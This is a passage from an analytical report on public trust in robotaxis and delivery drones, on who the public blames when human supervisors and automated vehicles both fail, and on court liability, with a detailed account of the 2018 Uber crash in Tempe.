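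How well these substitutes work depends on whether anyone is watching. Motional's remote assistants can't see into the cabin, so they would not notice a fight in the back seat. Someone else would have to monitor the cabin, or a frightened passenger would have to call for help in front of the person they fear. A staff member on board can step in before anyone asks.

The study near Salzburg with an annoying passenger is only weak evidence that people can cope alone. The volunteers mentioned him less than anything else when explaining how safe they felt, but he was deliberately only a mild nuisance, and they knew the 90-second trip was part of a study. It did not test how people would feel with a drunk stranger at midnight, which researchers could not ethically do.

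Passengers can also fear the human on board. In *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, Pan, Stephens and colleagues (2025) surveyed 580 people online about automated taxis with a safety operator either in the vehicle or connected remotely. People who saw more risk in ordinary ride-hailing were more inclined to use a taxi with a remote operator, but no more inclined to use one with an operator on board.

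One possible explanation for the result is that passengers who are uneasy about getting into a stranger's car gain nothing from automation if a stranger is still in the front seat. Another is that the people surveyed may have been worried about bad driving by humans, in which case they would also not want an operator who could take the wheel. Pan and colleagues found that people who trusted the safety operators more saw less risk and were more willing to use the services, so it matters who the operator is and what passengers know about them.

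*How Testing Impacts Willingness to Use and Share Autonomous Shuttles with Strangers* (2024) reports on a suburban pilot in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic gave people a reason to avoid sharing a small cabin with a steward. It surveyed 922 people at the start and 608 at the end about riding without a steward and about social distancing. Trust in the shuttles and optimism about technology both significantly influenced people's willingness to use them.

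### Someone to call

The volunteers in the Salzburg experiment most clearly wanted a human for reasons that had little to do with driving. All of them wanted to be able to contact someone in a control room if the shuttle stopped unexpectedly. Eleven wanted this contact in an emergency or if another passenger harassed them. Only five wanted it for ordinary questions about routes and timetables, which a screen can answer.

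A remote person can explain to passengers why they have stopped and when they will move much more easily than serve as a backup driver, because the explanation doesn't require a reaction within three seconds. Even a recorded message might help for the first minute. In the experiment, passengers who had not made contact within 60 seconds heard an announcement about a technical problem.

But human support reassures passengers only if someone answers. During the San Francisco power cut, even emergency dispatchers had trouble getting through to Waymo. Passengers are most likely to want help when many vehicles have stopped together, which is also when the staff are busiest. A company that advertised constant human support and then left people waiting in a dark junction might damage their trust more than one that promised less.

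Pan and colleagues found that how easy the service seemed to use strongly influenced people's intention to travel with an operator on board. With a remote operator, the main influences were other people's opinions and practical conditions such as roads and communications. It makes sense that people would care about the connection when it is their only link to the operator.

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of the human supervisor. The European survey changed only the supervisor, but most respondents were imagining the ride. The bus and shuttle trials used real vehicles but did not compare similar passengers with and without a supervisor. A better experiment would use the same vehicle on the same route and randomly assign passengers to travel with an operator who could drive, an attendant who could not, a call button that a person answered promptly, or no human support that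 they knew of.

If passengers felt as safe with the attendant as with the operator, that would suggest they mostly wanted company or protection. If they felt nearly as safe with the call button, companies could meet most of the demand with staff in an office. The experiment would need to include night trips and unplanned stops, because passengers would feel safe with almost any arrangement on a daytime trip through a business park.

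### People who live under delivery drones

Nobody is on board a delivery drone, so the people affected are customers waiting for a parcel and neighbours who may not have ordered anything. Unlike robotaxi passengers, who choose to ride and can refuse to do so again, neighbours can't opt out of the drones overhead. We therefore can't infer from surveys of bus passengers and car users how drone customers and neighbours feel about a human supervisor.

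People watching a drone cross the street also can't tell whether a pilot is flying it, whether someone in an office is responsible for it and 80 other drones, or whether anyone is paying attention. A neighbour who hears about a pilot who can't steer the drones might be less reassured than the phrase "human oversight" suggests.

Human oversight may even make some people feel less secure. A member of staff who can see the passengers on a bus offers protection, but someone watching a back garden through a drone's camera could feel like an intruder. A neighbour might therefore be happier to hear that Wing's pilots get no live video. Without video, though, the pilot can't spot a child running towards a parcel. Companies that describe their human supervision to the public will have to explain what the supervisor can and can't see.

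Customers waiting for a delivery have more practical worries, such as where to stand, when it is safe to approach and what to do if the drone hovers without dropping the parcel. A clear message could settle most of these. People need to reach somebody after a crash. The household whose garage was hit in the Amazon crash near Detroit would have needed to know whom to call and whether it was safe to go near the battery. A remote supervisor could have helped with that even if they could not have prevented the crash.

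## What passengers want and what the industry assumes

Robotaxi companies and carmakers expect the public to eventually accept driverless cars. They expect people to trust the cars if crash figures are good, and to feel less nervous after a first ride. They tend to treat the humans who back up the software as a temporary measure, and they assume passengers will behave sensibly in a car with nobody in charge. Surveys best support the expectation about first rides, although many people who have taken one were already keen.

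### Crash figures and public confidence

When IIHS published new research on Waymo's crash rate in July 2026, Waymo said the research reinforced "the significant safety benefits of the Waymo Driver" (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). An obvious reason to publicise the figures is to make people trust its cars, though Waymo did not say they would have that effect.

American confidence in self-driving vehicles has barely moved since 2023. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) gives an index, out of 100, of people's comfort with fully automated vehicles and their interest in buying one. The index was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024, and 39 in April 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so confusion about what the cars are can't be the whole problem. JD Power, a market research company that sells its data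 to carmakers, surveyed only vehicle owners. That leaves out people without cars, who may have the most use for a robotaxi.

AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks drivers similar questions every year. In January 2025, 13% said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The survey covered 888 drivers, so sampling error could account for much of the rise.

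AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a longer period. Drivers' trust in Level 4 and Level 5 systems to prevent crashes fell over those years, and so did their comfort with robotaxis. Their trust in Level 2 systems rose, even though partial automation has no clear record of preventing crashes and more highly automated cars do.

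The Foundation suspects that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes is partly responsible. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Drivers may simply like being able to take the wheel. The robotaxi question also described a Level 5 car, which can drive anywhere at any time and which no company offers.

Some of the Foundation's figures look worse for the industry than they are. Among 316 drivers who answered in both 2019–20 and 2024–25, about 57% of those who had preferred Level 4 or Level 5 later chose a lower level, but around half of those who had preferred Level 0 or Level 1 chose a higher one. People who start at the top of a scale can only move down, so random changes of mind would produce some of this drift towards the middle.

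### How much safer the cars would have to be

Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers. Of the respondents who had never ridden in a robotaxi, 64% would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

That phrase has no number attached, so whether Waymo already qualifies depends on which number one picks. The overall figure from IIHS is a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, or about a third as many crashes. Most people would probably call that significantly safer, but Bryan Reimer's "magnitudes safer" would require a tenth as many, or fewer. Streetsblog NYC reports reductions of 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where a cautious person could reasonably want a larger reduction. Differences in which crashes count as police-reportable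 may explain some of the gap between the cities.

Some people would still refuse a robotaxi at any level of safety. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American poll in which 48% would choose a taxi with a human driver even if the robotaxi were cheaper. When the robotaxi was both cheaper and guaranteed to be safe, 32% still chose the human. About a third of the people who had been willing to pay extra for a driver changed their minds when safety was guaranteed. The effect would be smaller in practice, because no company can guarantee safety and few people would believe one that did.

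Many objections to driverless cars are about things other than crashes, such as job losses, and a good safety record will not resolve them. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that about 85% of 4,631 American adults surveyed expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect job losses and wider inequality. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports that more than 60% in Britain expect a negative effect on jobs, a bigger worry than safety.

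The industry is right that people care about safety. Personal safety was the most common concern in the JD Power survey, at 60%. But 58% were worried about how the car would handle an emergency, and they can learn little about that from a crash rate per million miles. A passenger stuck at a dark junction, for example, wants to know who will get the car moving.

### What a ride changes

*Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds*, an Auto Express article about a survey by the Chinese carmaker XPeng, quotes the company's president, Brian Gu, as saying that Europe "isn't waiting for more features, it's waiting for more exposure". The headline figure is doubtful because the article also gives shares of 34% for the UK and 63% for Spain. With six countries counted equally, those two alone would put the average above 16% even if nobody in the other four agreed, so the figures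 must come from different questions.

Better evidence supports Gu's general point. In Cox's survey, 83% of those who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle said their opinion of the technology had improved. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports an average satisfaction score of 8.53 out of 10 among robotaxi riders. It also found that 76% of riders were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 34% of people who had only seen robotaxis in their own city and 20% of the general public. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 40% of people who had already taken a driverless ride expected to feel extremely or very comfortable in such a car, but only 5% of people who had never taken one did.

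People who are already comfortable are more likely to choose to ride. This self-selection could by itself explain why riders were eight times as likely as non-riders to be comfortable, so the gap does not show that riding made people more comfortable.

In Pew Research Center's survey, riders were eight times as likely as non-riders to be very comfortable, but this gap could exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. In a group of 2,000 people matching Pew's figures, 100 have ridden and 1,900 have not, and 40 of the riders and 95 of the others are very comfortable. If riding had no effect, the same 135 people were very comfortable before anyone rode. Of those 135, 40 chose to ride, or about 30%, compared with 60 of the 1,865 less comfortable people, or about 3%. This explanation therefore requires very comfortable people to be about nine times as likely as others to try a ride.

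Self-selection clearly explains some of the ninefold difference, though probably not all of it. In JD Power's 2023 survey, 47% of riders gained trust from the ride and 2% lost it, according to AutoInformed. The other 51% said the ride had maintained trust that was already high, so about half the riders had no fear to begin with. JD Power also questioned only 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, some of whom had seen a robotaxi but not ridden in one.

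Asking the same group before and after a ride avoids part of the problem. DG Cities, a British urban innovation company, did this in 2021 during Project Endeavour, a government-funded trial in London. Houghton reports in *Is the public ready for self-driving cars?* that the share of participants who believed self-driving cars were safe rose from 68.3% to 83.6%, and the share who found them trustworthy rose from 71.3% to 87.2%. The first increase equals about half of the share who had not already thought the cars safe.

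The volunteers weren't typical Londoners, though. In DG Cities' national survey, only 29.9% believed that self-driving vehicles would be safer than traditional ones. "Safer" is a higher bar than "safe", so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap of nearly 40 points suggests that the volunteers started out much keener than the public. They also rode with two trained staff, who supervised the car and answered questions. The trial is decent evidence that a hosted ride reassures people who are willing to take one, but it can't show whether a car without staff would reassure someone who would have declined the invitation.

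Houghton thinks trials or education could plausibly convince the 25.9% who were undecided nationally, which is probably true for some of them. The 44.2% who disagreed are harder to persuade and also less likely to volunteer.

Riding in an autonomous vehicle can also make people more comfortable with the technology without noticeably changing national polls, because so few people have taken a ride. If 5% of adults had ridden, and riding made an extra 35 in every 100 of them comfortable, national comfort would rise by less than two percentage points. Flat polls are therefore weak evidence against the industry's belief that experience makes people comfortable.

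Survey estimates of how many people have ridden in a driverless car differ. Cox puts the figure at 18% of Americans, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Growth since Pew's survey can't explain the difference of about 35 million adults, because Waymo provided only roughly 15 million paid trips between February and October, many of them to regular customers. Some of Cox's respondents may have been thinking of a ride in a friend's Tesla, or its sample may have included more enthusiasts. In either case, the 83% whose opinion improved may not all have been in a driverless car.

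London could provide a better test. Robotaxis began to appear there after Transport for London granted licences in August 2026. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the poll. If exposure makes people more comfortable, as Gu expects, comfort should rise faster in London over the next year or two than in British cities without robotaxis.

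### The staff riders seldom see

Gu also said that XPeng would "keep the driver in charge while we earn the right to automate more", which treats human control as a temporary stage before further automation. Waymo's emphasis on its falling rate of requests to remote staff suggests the same view. No company has said that passengers needn't know about these staff. Waymo has published an explanation of what its agents do, and its cars have a button for calling support. But companies keep the rate of interventions secret, so passengers can't learn how often the car needs help.

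Many people want human help within reach when they ride in an autonomous vehicle. In Cox's survey, 61% of those who had never ridden in one were uncomfortable about riding without a human driver. When JD Power asked in 2024 what an ideal robotaxi service should offer, an emergency button to reach local emergency services was among the most important items. The Europeans who preferred an on-board supervisor to a remote one, and a remote one to none, wanted much the same thing.

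Riders also like having no driver in the car. In the 2024 JD Power survey, 77% of respondents would choose a robotaxi over a ride-hailing car for a private conversation if the price were the same. Respondents preferred a human driver in a part of town they didn't know well. Riders who choose a robotaxi for privacy may still be seen, because Waymo's support staff can look at cabin camera footage to check for mess or respond to unusual activity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

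A survey by the consultancy McKinsey suggests that people value having a human driver, even a remote one. *Are consumers ready for remote driving?* asked about 1,500 car owners in China, Germany and the United States about a service in which someone elsewhere steers their car over a video link. About 65% said they were likely or very likely to use it. Of those with a preference, 58% chose remote driving over autonomous driving. A third had no preference, so about 39% of everyone surveyed preferred remote driving and 28% preferred autonomous driving.

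McKinsey ran the survey to help carmakers judge the commercial prospects of remote driving, and its article encourages them to offer it to owners of premium cars first. The result may still be right, but most respondents were presumably imagining a service they had never used. They generally rated remote driving higher on features such as cost and handling emergencies. Network delay makes a sudden emergency one of the worst situations for a remote driver, so people may be comforted by human control that would do little to help them in an emergency.

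Whether openness about remote staff raises or lowers trust is still uncertain. In early 2026, senators learned in public that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's report followed. JD Power collected its 2026 data in April, after both disclosures, and its index was the same as in 2024. The news therefore caused no obvious collapse in confidence. But many respondents may never have heard it, and a small loss of trust could have cancelled out a gain from something else, such as Waymo's expansion.

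*New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), published that month by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, found that 79% of Americans want safety standards for remote staff who guide driverless vehicles. It also found that 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns about sharing the road with driverless cars. The group campaigns for such rules, and few people oppose safety standards when asked about them in a poll. The results show that people want someone to check on the companies, but not whether learning about the remote staff changed anyone's willingness to ride.

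Disclosure could reassure some passengers and worry others, depending on what they had assumed. Publishing how often the staff change what a car does could lower trust if the number is high, but that trust would be better calibrated. In the JD Power release, Reimer also calls for openness, along with clear accountability. Openness seems wise, if only because it lets a company explain the role of its staff to customers before a senator does.

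### Passengers who fall asleep

Ditto Kasendar, the passenger firefighters woke in Los Angeles, had booked a six-minute trip. It ended nearly an hour before they opened the door. A remote assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911.

Austin's emergency services have had so many of these cases that they call the passengers "sleepers". According to the Los Angeles Times, the services recorded 99 calls in Waymo's first nine months in the city, or about one every three days. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco would not give a number and the companies don't publish one. Very few of Waymo's trips end this way.

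Sleeping in the back of a driverless car is no more reckless than sleeping on a train, because the passenger, unlike a Tesla driver, doesn't need to watch the road. It becomes a problem only if the passenger doesn't get out when the car arrives. A taxi driver would shout or shake the person awake, but a remote assistant can only talk and look through a camera. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require a call to 911.

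Austin dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3% of the calls, or roughly three of the 99, end with a trip to hospital. The company's caution makes sense, because leaving one seriously ill person in a parked car would be far worse than waking dozens of healthy ones. But the false alarms occupy city crews who might be needed elsewhere. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who questioned whether Waymo's cars count as Level 4, told the paper that a company has less incentive to fix a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it.

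Waymo could send its own staff to wake passengers, but they might arrive later than an ambulance, which would be dangerous for the few who are ill. A sensor that detected breathing might help more, since dispatchers could send fewer crews to people who were asleep.

Passengers also spill drinks, vomit, and leave doors open, so companies have to pay gig workers to close them. At least two passengers have given birth in the cars. The companies expected some of this. "Life happens," a Waymo spokesperson said, adding that the company has trained staff ready to support riders and asks riders to treat the cars with respect. Waymo charges $50 to clean up a mess that a rider reports and $100 if the next passenger finds it first. One regular rider in Los Angeles who had stepped in dog mess used the call button to report it. The staff thanked her, sent the car to the depot after her trip, and charged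 her nothing.

Kasendar, who rides with Waymo four or five times a week, said the response to his nap made him even more likely to use the service. He paid only the original $8 fare.

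## Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

People give a passenger in a driverless car some of the blame for a crash, even though the passenger cannot prevent it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) told American participants about a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian it should have avoided. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the blame of the car or its maker at about 76 and that of the person on board at about 33. Other participants, who read about a car that made the same mistake while a human was supposed to be supervising it, rated the human at 70 and the machine at about 60.

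In experiments like this one, participants read a short crash story and rate how much each party is to blame. Researchers vary one detail between participants, such as who was driving or who failed to step in. Participants usually rate each party separately, so the ratings needn't add up to 100 and someone can blame both the driver and the manufacturer heavily.

### Cause, blame and liability

Someone can be causally, morally or legally responsible for a crash. They are causally responsible if they contributed to it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, which depends on what they could have done and should have known. They are legally responsible if a court could punish them or make them pay.

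A Waymo agent wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, which helped cause the car to pass the bus illegally. The agent may have deserved little blame if the picture was unclear. If the car had hit a child, Waymo would probably have paid any compensation, whatever people thought of the agent.

Experiments often don't separate these meanings. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of blame and cause after finding no significant difference between them. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, deliberately asked a broad question about how "responsible" each party was. Neither measure shows who people think should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors and generative AI, distinguishes moral blame from financial responsibility. A person could blame a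 careless driver and still want the manufacturer to compensate the victim.

### When both drivers make a mistake

In another experiment, Awad and colleagues gave 786 Americans stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver drove, and the second driver watched and was supposed to correct errors. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine main driver with a human second driver resembles Tesla's Autopilot.

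In one story, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the second driver failed to swerve. In the other, the main driver was safely on course when the second driver swerved into a pedestrian.

| Main driver | Second driver | What went wrong | Human's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | Neither swerved | 73 | 57 |
| Human | Machine | Neither swerved | 78 | 53 |
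| Machine | Human | Human swerved wrongly | 87 | 16 |
| Human | Machine | Machine swerved wrongly | 19 | 84 |

When only one driver erred, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both erred, they blamed the human more than the machine, whichever role the human had.

When both drivers failed to swerve, each driver's blame rating was about 74 in cars with two humans and about 68 in cars with two machines. Pairing a human with a machine lowered the machine's rating by 11 to 15 points but left the human's roughly unchanged, so the human did not take on the machine's share of the blame. Participants thought humans and machines equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the reduction.

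The gap was much smaller in a more representative sample. The researchers later rewrote the story in which both drivers erred as a realistic newspaper article. The human's rating was about 11 points higher than the machine's among 375 people recruited online, but less than three points higher among 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population. Both groups read the same kind of article, so the difference probably comes from who answered.

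Awad and colleagues warn that juries may go too easy on manufacturers when both drivers err, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to compensate. They point out that carmakers did little to protect people in a crash until the law required it, because the public blamed crashes on bad driving. That precedent is a reasonable argument for regulation, but a three-point gap is weak evidence about what juries will do.

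The ratings also suggest that a supervisor who is unsure what to do, and mainly wants to avoid blame, has some reason to leave the automation alone. In the car that resembles Autopilot, a human who wrongly took over received a blame rating of 87, while one who wrongly did nothing received 73. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the machine had also erred in the second case.

### AI as a tool, a trainee and a manager

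Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, tested whether the human's role changes who gets the blame. They recruited 321 people in Britain, then a nationally representative sample of 1,042, and kept 301 and 988 after attention checks. Each participant read about one of three arrangements, applied both to driving and to air traffic control:

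- **AI tool:** the AI analyses information and the human decides. The human makes a misjudgement based on the AI's miscalculation.
- **AI trainee:** the AI acts under human supervision. It makes a misjudgement and the human fails to intervene.
- **AI manager:** the AI controls everything, with no human intervention. It makes a misjudgement that creates a safety risk.

Participants rated their trust in the human and the AI from 1 to 10, how much they would blame each for a failure, and how much they would trust each once the fault had been fixed.

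In the representative sample, people trusted the human more than the AI in every arrangement. Trust in the AI was 2.5 points lower for air traffic control and 1.8 points lower for driving. Averaged over the three arrangements, people also blamed the AI more, by about half a point in air traffic control and 0.7 in driving. When the AI was the trainee, however, people blamed the human supervisor more, in both settings and in most of the demographic groups that the researchers compared.

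Trust in both the human and the AI fell after the failure, but people still trusted a human who had failed more than they had trusted the AI before the failure. Mei and colleagues say in one place that trust in humans fell more and in another that trust in the AI did. Their figures show little difference, with trust falling slightly more for humans in air traffic control and slightly more for the AI in driving.

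People thought about driving and air traffic control quite differently. The smaller sample was much less aware of AI being used in air traffic control, and rated the worst possible outcome there as more serious, at 9.3 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for driving. Supervisors still got more of the blame in both settings, so the pattern probably isn't specific to cars.

The exception matters because the trainee arrangement is the closest of the three to the work of a Level 2 driver or a safety driver. The public therefore seems to blame humans most readily in a job they do badly. A company that adds a supervisor could protect its product's reputation even if the supervisor prevents very few crashes.

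The experiment can't show that supervision alone caused the shift, because the human failed differently in each arrangement. The human using the AI tool made a commission error by acting on bad information, while the trainee's supervisor made an omission error by failing to step in. People may be more forgiving of someone misled by a machine. The word "trainee" could also have affected the answers, since most people expect an instructor to answer for a learner's mistakes, and few drivers think of themselves as their car's instructor.

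### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect an automated system by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. This can happen without anybody planning it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. Early headlines blamed human error.

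Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the plane's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning then started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

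Elish applies the idea of the moral crumple zone to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also treats the driver as a moral crumple zone, and reports that prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide.

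This case is less clear-cut than the other two. Investigators said the safety driver may have been streaming a programme on her phone, which would be a serious lapse. Even if she deserved a good deal of blame, she may also have received some that belonged to Uber, which had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s when technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer responsible. Elish therefore expects operators to take the most blame soon after a highly publicised accident, particularly when the machine has worked as designed. The cases illustrate how this happens but can't show how often, and Elish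 writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability.

### Blame and the ability to act

If the argument is right, people will blame supervisors even when they have little chance of preventing a crash. Beckers and colleagues tested this with 250 licensed drivers and analysed the responses of 238. In each story, a partly automated car had driven well for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled its driver to take over at once. The driver did not, and the car crashed.

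The driver had been paying full attention, or had been distracted briefly or for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to do something else, such as look for a podcast or read the news. Others had let their minds wander to dinner or holiday plans.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that distraction made a takeover harder, but did not shift responsibility to the car or its maker as a result. They blamed daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had chosen to read the news.

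That supports Elish, but the title's claim that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" these crashes goes further than the participants did. The published statistics imply that they rated a distracted driver's ability to take control at about 41 out of 100 and an attentive driver's at about 75, so they thought the task was difficult but not impossible. It is also reasonable to blame people whose own choices made them less able to react, as with drunk drivers. That justifies blaming a driver who was listening to a podcast, but it is a weaker reason to blame one whose mind wandered, since monotonous supervision makes minds wander.

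Many participants said that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known that it needed watching. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention held the driver less responsible. Beckers and colleagues had not told participants about the research on those limits, and most of them had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Whether an expert's explanation would change their minds is still unknown.

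### When blame moves to the manufacturer

Other research shows blame moving in the opposite direction as automation increases. Mei and colleagues summarise several studies in which blame shifted gradually from drivers to automated cars, and another in which the combined blame on manufacturers, government bodies and others also rose. In experiments that Beckers and colleagues cite, people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the human had no switch, wheel or pedals to override the car.

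These findings fit with the results for partial automation if people judge control by the equipment in front of the driver. A steering wheel looks like control, even if the driver has three seconds to use it after an hour of watching. Removing the wheel makes the lack of control obvious. (People doing the job may judge it differently, as Faas and colleagues found when drone overseers with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash.)

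On this evidence, the moral crumple zone describes partial automation well and driverless cars less well. It is less clear whether it fits remote assistants. They don't steer the car, but a headline saying that a human told it to go could make them seem in charge. None of these experiments tested that role.

People sometimes blame the crew even when the vehicle drives itself. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance so highly automated that the crew did not need to touch the wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary trip, 21 chose the crew on board, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department.

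For an emergency trip, 19 of the 34 staff still named the crew as the responsible party. Staff trusted the ambulance less in emergencies and were less willing to ride in it, but 30 named the same party both times. The 18 who named the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

These answers are surprising because the staff were assigning responsibility to people like themselves, who might be treating a patient at the time. They may have been thinking of professional duty, since ambulance crews are used to answering for what happens on a call. The survey covered a single station. It did not describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have intervened, so some staff may have pictured a colleague who had time to brake. One participant said they would not use automated driving if the driver might have to answer for a crash that happened while the system was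 in control.

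## How courts have divided liability

The three best-known American cases concern fatal crashes in which someone behind the wheel was responsible for supervising the car. The crashes happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and in Gardena, California, and Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. The drivers in Tempe and Gardena got probation, and prosecutors charged neither company. After the Key Largo crash, a jury found the driver twice as responsible as Tesla but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

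### What each side has to prove

Only the state can bring a criminal case, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ordinary carelessness is seldom enough for a conviction. Drivers are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway, and criminally negligent if they fail to notice a risk that almost anyone would have noticed. Prosecutors can also charge a company, but a guilty state of mind is hard to prove when many employees each made part of a decision.

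In a civil case, an injured person, or the family of someone who died, sues for money and has to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. They can sue a driver for negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would. They can also sue a company for its own negligence and, usually, for that of an employee at work. Uber employed the safety driver in Tempe, so blaming her would not have protected it from a civil claim. Tesla did not employ the drivers in Gardena and Key Largo, so it had more to gain from blaming them.

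A manufacturer may also have to pay if its product was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes two tests that Florida courts apply to a product's design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Jurors must judge the product by what engineers knew when the company made it. In a separate claim, called failure to warn, the plaintiff argues that the company did not tell people enough about a danger.

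When several parties are at fault, a Florida jury assigns each a percentage of the fault, and each normally pays only that percentage of the compensation. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish and deter. To win them, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, that means a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

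### Tempe and the safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could not avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency merely to soften an impact, leaving that to the operator.

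Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber provided for operators, but the tablet's data showed no interaction around that time.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet, nearly ten seconds away at 45 mph. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the operator had less time than that.

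The NTSB also called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had not done enough to control that risk. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage. When they did check it between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of her.

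Volvo later simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have responded. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Although the simulation assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking might have made up for both Vasquez's inattention and the failure of Uber's software.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so Arizona prosecutors had to decide whether to bring charges. Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 she announced finding no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Maricopa County prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation,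 according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

Uber's failings were spread over several decisions, and a prosecutor would have had to show that the company was criminally careless rather than badly run. The case against Vasquez was much simpler, because records showed her phone streaming a programme throughout the trip. Uber still settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on terms it did not disclose.

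### Gardena and the first felony charge

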